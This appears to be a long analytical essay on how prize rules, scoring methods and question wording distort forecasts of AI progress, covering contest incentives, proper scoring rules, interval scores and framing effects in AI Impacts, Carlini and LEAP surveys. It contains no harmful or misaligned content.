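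In one example, a forecaster knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while the others know nothing and always report 50%. The informed forecaster is more likely to win by moving halfway towards the crowd, reporting 70% instead of 90% and 30% instead of 10%, than by reporting honestly. Honest reports beat the crowd only if the more likely result occurs on more than 70% of the questions, while hedged reports need it on more than 60%. In a contest with 12 questions, hedging raises the informed forecaster's chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. It worsens the expected score but makes a very bad score less likely.

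Monroe and colleagues also find that honest reporting is nearly the best strategy when there are two forecasters, each thinks the contest is fairly even, and each is unsure what the other will report. Each forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with their score, so maximising the expected score comes close to maximising the chance of first place. The largest distortion worth making is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

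Real contests seldom meet these conditions. If the two forecasters differ in skill, a long contest will reveal the difference and the race will no longer be even. If there are many good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among the others, which again encourages exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suspect this is usually the case. They suggest showing less of the leaderboard during a contest, because entrants who know they are far ahead or behind have the strongest reasons to distort their answers.

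### Lotteries that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They therefore use a lottery. Each of the n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organisers adjust it according to performance:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

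The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The adjustments to the entrants' chances of winning add up to zero, so the chances still add up to 100%. An entrant can't affect the others' average score, so the only way to improve their chance of winning is to improve their own expected score, which requires an honest report. In the example with ten entrants, reporting 100% instead of 70% now reduces the chance of winning from 10% to 9.1%.

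In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed comparing each forecaster with the average of the others. They used the comparison to decide payments, which Witkowski and colleagues turned into chances of winning.

In a contest with several questions, the organisers average each entrant's chances of winning over all of them. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy even when the questions are related, but skill has almost no effect on who wins, because no entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. On a leaderboard of 413 people, like the one for AI Digest's survey, even a perfect forecaster would win less than 0.5% of the time.

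In Witkowski and colleagues' other version, each question has its own lottery. The winner of each lottery gets one point, and the entrant with the most points wins the prize. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster will almost certainly win. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy also requires entrants to believe the questions are independent, which would be unreasonable in a contest about AI.

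Frongillo and colleagues pick the winner with a method from machine learning called multiplicative weights. The organisers add up each entrant's scores, multiply the total by a small number η, and take the exponential of the result. Each entrant's chance of winning is their exponential divided by the sum of everyone's, and the organisers draw the winner at random using these chances. When η is small, changing the answer to one question changes the chance of winning almost in proportion to the change in score, so an entrant has little to gain from misreporting their beliefs. If η is 0.0025, nobody benefits from reporting a probability more than one percentage point away from what they believe. The proof assumes that forecasters consider the events independent.

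Such a small η means the contest needs a huge number of questions to find a good forecaster. With eleven questions, someone who got everything exactly right would be only 2.8% more likely to win than someone who got everything completely wrong. Suppose a contest has 100 entrants, and its organisers want to be 90% sure of choosing someone whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. Frongillo and colleagues' formulas give that guarantee with about 410,000 questions for the separate lotteries and 152,000 for multiplicative weights. An ordinary contest would need about 1,400 if everyone were honest. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer questions would often be enough, but no AI contest has anywhere near this many.

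### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful contest that has used either kind of lottery. Because organisers want the same forecasts and outcomes always to produce the same winner, *WOMAC* looks for a way to reduce distortion without random draws.

They blame the noise in outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who sensibly reported 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. Comparing the forecast with the true probability would be fairer, and they prove that under fairly broad conditions honesty would then be a best response to other honest forecasters, even with a single prize. Since organisers don't know the true probabilities, the proposed method estimates them from the forecasts:

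1. For each entrant and question, the organisers set aside that entrant's forecasts and the outcome of that question.
2. They find which of the other entrants were most accurate on the remaining questions. The top 5% worked well in tests.
3. They average those people's forecasts for the question and measure the entrant's squared distance from the average.
4. They add up the distances over all the questions, and the entrant with the lowest total wins.

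The method was tested on data from two past contests, including the blog's contest for 2023, where 1,683 entrants had answered all 50 questions. The new scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. But the paper does not prove that the method itself makes honesty the best strategy, and past data can't show how people would behave if they knew about it.

The method could work badly for surprises in AI, because it could penalize a forecaster for knowing something that the best of the others didn't. The median revenue forecast among AI Digest's entrants was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. If the most accurate entrants on the other questions had also forecast about $16 billion, someone who correctly said $30 billion would have received a poor score. Ordinary contests have a different problem, which is that they give too much credit to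 lucky guesses.

### Sharing the prize pool

Dividing the prize money among many entrants according to their scores can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but the choice of formula matters. The table uses the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, where nine people report 70% and the tenth is deciding what to report. In the last three rows, the score is again 1 minus the Brier score.

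| Prize rule | Expected share from reporting 70% | Expected share from reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best score | 10% | 70% |
| Equal shares, adjusted by the gap from the others' average score | 10% | 9.1% |
| Shares proportional to score | 10% | 7.6% |
| Shares proportional to the tenth power of the score | 10% | 15.5% |

Under Kilgour and Gerchak's adjusted shares, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Witkowski and colleagues point out that shares proportional to the score instead encourage people to lean towards the less likely outcome, because each score is divided by the total. In this example the best report is about 58%. If the event doesn't happen, everyone scores badly, so each point is worth a larger share of the prize pool, and a forecaster who leaned towards that outcome has more points. The rule therefore rewards people for being more cautious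 than their beliefs justify, although the gain is tiny, with an expected share of 10.2% instead of 10%.

Steep formulas have the opposite effect. When payouts depend on the tenth power of the score, most of the money goes to whoever is slightly ahead, and reporting 100% pays again. Sempere describes the same trade-off in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, for a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the rewards are too flat, people may copy the crowd instead of doing any work, and if they are too steep, people exaggerate as they would for a single prize.

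### What forecasting platforms reward

Scoring systems can distort forecasts even without prizes. Sempere and Lawsen examined those of Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus in 2021 and found several distorting incentives that applied even to people who only wanted a good score.

Forecasters who choose their questions can protect a good average Brier score by skipping the uncertain ones. For someone with an average of 0.09, any forecast between 30% and 70% will make the average worse, whatever happens. Even if an event really has a 50% chance, skipping the question is better for their score than honestly forecasting 50%. A total score measured against the crowd instead encourages forecasters to answer every question. The crowd's average forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average, so anyone can gain points steadily by copying it, even without knowing the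 subject. A top-50 forecaster on Metaculus thought that someone who copied the crowd's median there could reach the top 100 within a few months.

The most serious fault was in the rule used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise will not happen within the year. If it happens, the question closes early and the first two weeks count as its whole lifetime. If it doesn't, those weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A low forecast can therefore hurt the score much more than a high one, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks instead of the true 10%.

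This fault pushes forecasts towards "soon" on any question that closes when the event happens, regardless of what the crowd thinks. Many questions about AI milestones close this way. On a platform with this fault, forecasts of early dates could look like optimism about AI when they were a result of the scoring rule.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, which had a $50,000 prize fund, attracted few forecasts in its first round. The organisers then required each entrant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. Sempere and Lawsen report that entrants still knew sharing an insight would reduce their expected winnings. One of the ten best forecasters on Metaculus told them about commenting less over time for this reason, especially in tournaments with prize money.

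Metaculus has since introduced new forecast scores, a new leaderboard and medals, which staff member Christian Williams announced. Williams has also discussed accuracy measures that would leave out forecasts at or near the crowd's prediction, so that people couldn't gain by copying it. Another idea was to let users exclude a forecast from the score that compares them with other forecasters. Better scores can remove some of the faults that Sempere and Lawsen found, but a medal for a high rank still gives people a reason to forecast differently from the crowd.

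### Optimism only where the crowd is low

A single prize rewards forecasts that are both plausible and rare, whether they are high or low. In the earlier example of a benchmark that will end at 40% or 80%, suppose a forecaster thinks the high result has a 60% chance. If all nine rivals say 60, the forecaster does best by going higher, which gives a 60% chance of winning. If three rivals say 80 and the other six still say 60, joining the three gives only a 15% chance. Forecasting 50 gives a 40% chance, so someone who expects fast progress would do best by predicting slow progress.

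A prize therefore produces optimistic forecasts only if entrants think that the crowd's forecasts are too low or that too few rivals have made high ones. In a contest among cautious people, it could produce some very bold predictions of AI progress. Among close followers of AI, many of whom already expect fast progress, it could just as easily encourage pessimism. The three AI Futures Project staff who did well in AI Digest's survey gained most from forecasting above the median on hacking and below it on public concern. Nothing suggests that their forecasts differed from what they believed.

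The AI contests examined so far show no strategic exaggeration in their data, but none is a good test for it. AI Digest's survey apparently had no prize money, and its entrants' ranges were fairly well calibrated overall, which makes widespread overconfidence unlikely. The Metaculus tournament did have prize money and appears to be the one in which Prieto found no overall bias. That result can't rule out exaggeration, because exaggerations in opposite directions would have cancelled out in the combined forecast. A proper test would ask two similar groups the same AI questions at the same time, paying one group by score and offering the other a single prize.

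## How wide and how hedged AI forecasts have been

A prize for first place can make forecasters sound more certain than they are, but many people give narrow ranges even when they have nothing to win. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini, who researches the security of language models, asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini, 2024). He asked for a probability on half of the questions and, on the other half, for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. He offered respondents yearly emails about how accurate their forecasts were proving, and he mentioned no prize.

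### Ranges that could not all be right

Carlini (2025) published the forecasts in February 2025, before any of the questions had resolved. One question was about what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Respondents gave 90% ranges so narrow and so scattered that at least half of them would be wrong whatever the result, compared with about a tenth if the ranges were well calibrated. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100%.

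Some people put the top of their range below 50%. Carlini thought that when he launched the survey, OpenAI's o1 model could probably have beaten half the competitors in some contest, so these ranges may have been wrong from the start. By February, o3 ranked in the top 1% on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

Carlini's claim about half of the respondents covers only this question, but he says respondents were overconfident on every question. He based that broader judgement on the spread of answers, not on scoring them. He also doesn't say how many people answered. He capped answers to at least one question at $3 trillion, and many people reached the cap for 2030, so some ranges may be narrower than the respondents wanted.

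The forecasts for 2027 are not yet due, but later events already count against some of them. A few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. By spring 2026 valuations were close to $1 trillion, so they would have to halve for these people to be right. Another question was about how many theorems AI would be the first to prove. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so a range that ended at a handful has almost certainly failed, even though Carlini counts only systems that work without human input.

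Other narrow ranges excluded the possibility of little change. Many respondents ruled out an unemployment rate of 4%, which would have been close to no change. Most also seemed to expect at least 20% of the public to name AI as the most important issue, a level Carlini thought would be enormous. In the Gallup polls used for AI Digest's survey, 0.625% named computers or advancing technology at the end of 2025. Respondents were too sure of small changes on some questions and of large changes on others, so their overconfidence was not general optimism about AI.

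The people with the most dramatic expectations were sometimes less certain than others. Those who thought a single training run might cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure none would cost more than $1 billion. This is partly arithmetic, because a range that extends to $50 billion can be wider than one that stops at $1 billion. But almost everyone who allowed for an AI disaster with a million deaths also allowed for no deaths at all.

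### What a wide range costs

Counting how many ranges contain the answer is a poor way to score forecasters, because a range of 0 to 100 always succeeds. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery show to be proper, also penalises width. For a 90% range it is

width + 20 × (distance from the range to the outcome, if the outcome falls outside it),

and lower is better. Suppose a benchmark score ends the year at 80%.

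| 90% range | Width | Missed by | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 85 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 to 90 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 65 to 75 | 10 | 5 | 110 |

The range of 40 to 90 receives five times the penalty of the accurate narrow range, but less than half the penalty of the narrow range that misses by 5 points. The range that misses receives an even larger penalty than a range of 0 to 100, which gives no information.

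With a multiplier of 20, forecasters score best by giving their honest ranges. Raising the top of a range by one point worsens the score by 1 for certain, but improves it by 20 if the outcome is higher still, so raising the top is worthwhile if the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. The same holds at the bottom, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. The multiplier is 10 for an 80% range and 4 for a 50% range.

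Carlini applied similar reasoning to a question about self-driving cars. He thought there was probably more than a 5% chance that something would go badly wrong before 2027 and governments would ban them. A 90% range would then have to include zero, but fewer people included it than he expected.

When the possible answers differ by factors of ten, the scale can decide which forecast scores better. One of Carlini's respondents gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion for the most valuable AI companies. If the answer turns out to be $1 trillion, this range scores 19,998 when measured in billions of dollars, and the range of $300 billion to $500 billion scores 10,200. Lower is better, so the narrow range beats the wide one despite missing by $500 billion. Measured in powers of ten, the wide range scores 4.0 and the narrow one 6.2. On this second scale, an answer twice as high as expected counts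 as the same size of error as one half as high, which makes more sense for something that grows by multiplication.

### Ranges in other surveys

Other groups have chosen more realistic ranges than Carlini's readers seem to have. The 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were close to well calibrated overall, although only a minority of respondents gave one, and they may have been the more careful ones. Alexander found that by 2023, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been wrong only once at the 90% level. Forecasts of early dates for advanced AI can also have wide ranges. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for superintelligence, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

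Choosing a good range seems to be a separate skill from making a good single guess. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of interventions that the academics had studied. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters gave better ranges. The study was not about AI, where superforecasters' best guesses have been less accurate than experts'.

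LEAP's organisers ask each panellist for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, so the disagreement among experts was about as wide as the typical expert's own uncertainty.

Murphy and colleagues combine individual uncertainty and disagreement by giving every expert's distribution equal weight. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean forecasts. On work hours, the combined standard deviation is 22 percentage points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 16 points for individual uncertainty and 15 for disagreement. Across all the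 questions with ranges, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance. A policymaker who consulted one typical expert would therefore see only about 70% of the combined standard deviation (the square root of 0.49).

This doesn't prove that the experts are overconfident, since they may have different information. Murphy and colleagues also warn that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a distribution that isn't well calibrated.

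### Halfway between two trends

Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the slower and faster trends in AI progress. He doesn't specify what he means by "halfway", which can mean several things when a quantity grows exponentially.

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour. In two years, it would be able to do 8-hour tasks on the slower trend, where task length doubles every eight months, and 64-hour tasks on the faster trend, where it doubles every four months.

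| How the forecaster splits the difference | Forecast | If the slower trend holds | If the faster trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two results | 36 hours | 4.5 times too high | 1.8 times too low |
| Average the number of doublings (3 and 6) | 23 hours | 2.8 times too high | 2.8 times too low |
| Average the doubling times (8 and 4 months) | 16 hours | 2 times too high | 4 times too low |

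Averaging the doubling times produces a forecast much closer to the slower trend, even though the forecaster may believe they have treated the two trends equally. The faster trend continued, so all three forecasts were too low.

Todd also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. Even a modest chance of this can move the median a long way. If the two trends are equally likely and are the only possibilities, any figure from 8 to 64 hours is a valid median. But if the slower trend has a 40% chance, the faster one 40% and an even faster one 20%, the median is 64 hours. A forecaster who assigned these probabilities but answered 36 hours would be predicting less progress than their own probabilities imply.

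### What a score of 2% can grow into

Todd also mistook a logarithmic curve for a straight line, an error that matters most when scores are low. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when AI Digest's survey opened. Suppose it had been 1% six months earlier. The table continues that rise in three ways. The last column doubles the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved), so the score can never exceed 100%.

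| Months from now | Add 1 point every six months | Double the score | Double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 18 | 5% | 16% | 14% |
| 24 | 6% | 32% | 25% |
| 36 | 8% | Impossible (128%) | 57% |

The forecasts differ by one point after six months, too little to show which method is right, but after two years the doubling forecast is more than five times the additive one.

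None of these methods would have predicted the 24% that Binksmith and colleagues record for o3 in December 2024. In this example, the additive method would take 11 years to reach 24%, and the doubling method would take nearly two years.

The first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, gave a starting score of 19% for FrontierMath. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which implied that the odds would double about once in some sixteen months. By September 2026 the score was 94%, so the odds had doubled about six times. Reading the curve correctly would have helped, but progress also sped up. The odds doubled about once during 2025, starting from o3's 24%, and between four and five times in the first nine months of 2026.

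Todd made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of hard programming problems. He forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, but he reports that the actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He reviewed five forecasts and counts all but these two as inside his ranges. If he means the ranges between LEAP's 25th and 75th percentiles, which should contain only half of the outcomes, three out of five is about right. But two of those three are forecasts for the end of 2026 that have not resolved, and the two forecasts that missed were both far too low.

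### Honest uncertainty or reluctance to commit

Two forecasters may give the same middle estimate, one after weighing two scenarios and the other only to avoid embarrassment. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the range each gives around that estimate. In the example with two trends, a forecaster who takes both seriously might say 36 hours but would need a range of at least 8 to 64. A forecaster who gives a range of 30 to 42 is confident of a result that neither trend would produce.

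In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) recommends very wide margins of error. He writes that AI might surpass human experts at most valuable mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways, and that he expects something in between. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast as a whole. But he does say what would change his mind, which suggests he isn't using the wide range just to avoid commitment. He would be much more sceptical of rapid growth if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. If progress was levelling off, he would expect more models like GPT-4.5, which he considered only slightly better than GPT-4.

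Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their forecasts on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark in AI Digest's survey. People who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on past rates of improvement, although it was not always clear which data they had used. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called the answer a naive guess. Some of the highest forecasts exceeded 1.82, the estimated maximum score, probably because the respondents had not considered that the score had a limit. On this question the middle forecasts were better reasoned than many of the extreme ones, but only a few dozen people explained their answers.

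A group's average forecast may not match anyone's opinion. On one of Carlini's questions, about AI and games, most people were very confident, either that something would happen or that it wouldn't. If half of a group says 5% and half says 95%, the average is 50%, and a reader who sees only the average would think the group was unsure when it was sharply divided.

Later revisions are harder to get right by accident, so they are a better test of whether a forecaster was weighing both trends. Suppose a forecaster gives the two trends equal chances and then sees a result that is three times as likely on the faster one. The chance of the faster trend should rise to 75%, which moves the average forecast from 36 hours to 50 and the median to 64. A forecaster who stays at 36 was probably not weighing the trends. If a forecaster keeps having to revise in the same direction, the earlier revisions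 were probably too small.

Todd's later forecasts suggest that his midpoints reflected what he believed. He forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. From the 1.5 hours on record when the panel answered, this implies a doubling every three to five months, so he had stopped compromising between slow and fast progress and now expected fast progress. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra more than quadrupled her time-horizon forecast in under two months, which is also a much larger change than someone would make if they were only adjusting an old answer slightly.

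## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Small changes in the wording of long-range questions about AI have moved the typical answer by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, in which Katja Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question. A large difference between the groups must therefore come from the question rather than from who answered it.

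The fullest results are from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed analysis as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its forecasts do not seem to be public, apart from the answer on mathematics that Todd reported. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written around the time the peer-reviewed paper was published, lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The figures below therefore show what researchers thought three years ago.

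### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The organisers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

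Half of the respondents then estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Each set of answers gives three points on a curve of probability over time, so people with settled views should describe the same curve under either framing.

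*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The table gives the medians and those for a second question about occupations.

| Question | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 40 or 50 years | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) | 5 | 20 | 50 |
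| Every occupation | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) | 40 | 70 | 100 |

Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put the 50% point at 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years put it at 40. The 10% point also came twice as late in the second group, after 10 years instead of 5. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and got almost the same ratio, with a 50% chance after 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

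A gap of 17 years is larger than the change in researchers' views during the year ChatGPT came out, when the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That change still looks real, because the organisers used nearly identical questions in both surveys. Even the framing that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. A survey that keeps the same wording can track changes of opinion well even if nobody knows which wording gives the right forecast.

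Framing also affects forecasts of more ordinary milestones. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043. Among those asked for a year, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043. The median answer in the first group would therefore have been among the most cautious in the second.

Grace and colleagues do not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone with a vague view who is asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years may give round percentages that climb steadily, such as 10%, 30% and 50%. Someone asked when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90% has to name a date by which HLMI is nearly certain, and may choose one within a lifetime.

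The effect of framing, whatever its cause, makes it harder to judge whether researchers are too optimistic. The organisers assigned researchers to two framings at random. One group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040, and the other by about 2057. If HLMI arrived in 2048, the first group would look eight years too optimistic and the second nine years too pessimistic.

### Every task and every occupation

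A different set of respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor", which asks when "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people in every occupation. Logically, this should come no later than HLMI, or at least not long after, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do any job made up of tasks. But the combined forecast didn't reach a 50% chance of full automation until 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

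The medians in the table show how much answers from the same population can differ with the two kinds of wording. Researchers asked to name a year for tasks gave a median forecast of a 50% chance by 2043, while those asked to name a probability for occupations gave a median of 10% by 2073.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. The HLMI question was also the only one that told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a little of the gap, but hardly all of it. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and full automation a 12.3% chance. If disruption were the whole explanation, they would have to see at least a 65% chance of a disaster within 20 years bad enough to stop AI's progress.

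Another difference is that before answering the occupation question, people estimated when AI would automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific hard cases may have made the automation of all occupations seem further off. In an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest category of jobs named as the last was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Many respondents therefore seem to have had jobs like their own in mind, and AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics.

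Some respondents may also have misread the question. The organisers' testing suggested that people might assume that occupations include physical work but tasks do not, or that full automation requires companies to adopt the machines. The question rules out the second reading in four words. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of this field, describes the full-automation estimate as one that requires "economic deployment", so respondents with less time to check could have made the same mistake.

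A third way of asking gave dates close to those for HLMI. Researchers estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation of occupations. The occupation question therefore looks like the outlier, though this doesn't show that the earlier dates are right.

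Readers are much more likely to hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. The survey's reputation for predicting human-level AI by about mid-century therefore depends partly on which forecast people quote.

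### From thousands of answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date, which no respondent gave as an answer. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year, combining the two framings. Adamczewski redid the calculation in several ways to see how much each choice mattered.

Adamczewski replaced the paper's fitted curves with flexible ones that match each respondent's three answers exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were very poor, because the paper used a gamma distribution, which has only two parameters and cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

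The way of averaging mattered much more. Averaging the years people gave would be misleading, because a few respondents typed enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, against a median of 20, and for full automation the mean was 784,000. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the mean and the median can still be far apart. Suppose five researchers give these chances that a milestone will have arrived.

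| | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an early year | 1%, 5%, 10%, 60%, 90% | 33% | 10% |
| By a late year | 20%, 80%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 79% | 95% |

The two bold researchers pull the mean up in the early year, and the one sceptic pulls it down in the late year. The median does not depend on how extreme their answers are, so it starts lower than the mean and ends higher. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations.

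A single average also doesn't show how divided people were about full automation. Adamczewski found that the chances people's curves gave for 2080 and 2100 were near zero for one large group and near 100% for another.

Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives extreme answers more influence. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean drops to 1%. Adamczewski could not use this method for a headline figure because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result.

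He also pooled the questions on tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he considers them two ways of asking about the same event. The table compares his preferred result with his reproduction of the original method. He gets 2110 for full automation, compared with 2116 in the paper.

| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
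| Occupations only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same set of answers can support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski says he has moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence in using the median. Pooling stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions that respondents plainly did not treat as the same, and nothing suggests it is nearer the truth than 2047 or 2110.

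His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He would drop the single year and say that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. He would also show how much they disagree, since the middle half of them gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048. Some of this spread comes from differences in wording rather than opinion, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable".

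### The same two framings for machine experience

A survey on a different subject can be used to check whether fixed-years questions always produce later dates. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They used both framings.

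| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The two framings produce fairly similar answers for the near future but not for 2100. Researchers who named years gave a 90% chance by 2100, while those who named probabilities gave only 70%. The difference was larger among the public, who gave a 90% chance by 2075 when naming years and a 60% chance by 2100 when naming probabilities. AI Impacts' surveys found differences in the same direction.

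However, when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates of a 50% chance, they found no significant difference between the framings (p = 0.882), whereas AI Impacts had found a large gap at that point. The test may not be very sensitive, because the fixed-years version didn't ask about any date between 2034 and 2100. For many people the 50% point must have fallen in those 66 years, where only the shape of the fitted curve determined its date.

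The difference at the far end probably arises because respondents who had to name a year for each probability could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made respondents' dates too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes this gives a 75% chance that it ever will, so they could not truthfully name a year for 90%. AI Impacts' respondents could enter a very large number of years, and the very high averages suggest that some did.

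### LEAP's three scenarios

The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in the summer of 2025, led to a dispute about what the panelists had forecast. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can review the research on a topic as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

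The question was then "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities in their November 2025 report, as if the average expert had given rapid progress a 23% chance.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained that a forecaster's answer depends on how likely they think rapid progress is and on how well they expect the panel to recognise it.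 The four forecasters in the table hold different beliefs, but all would expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 70% | 5% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% |
| 19% | 80% | 10% |
| 8% | 60% | 20% |

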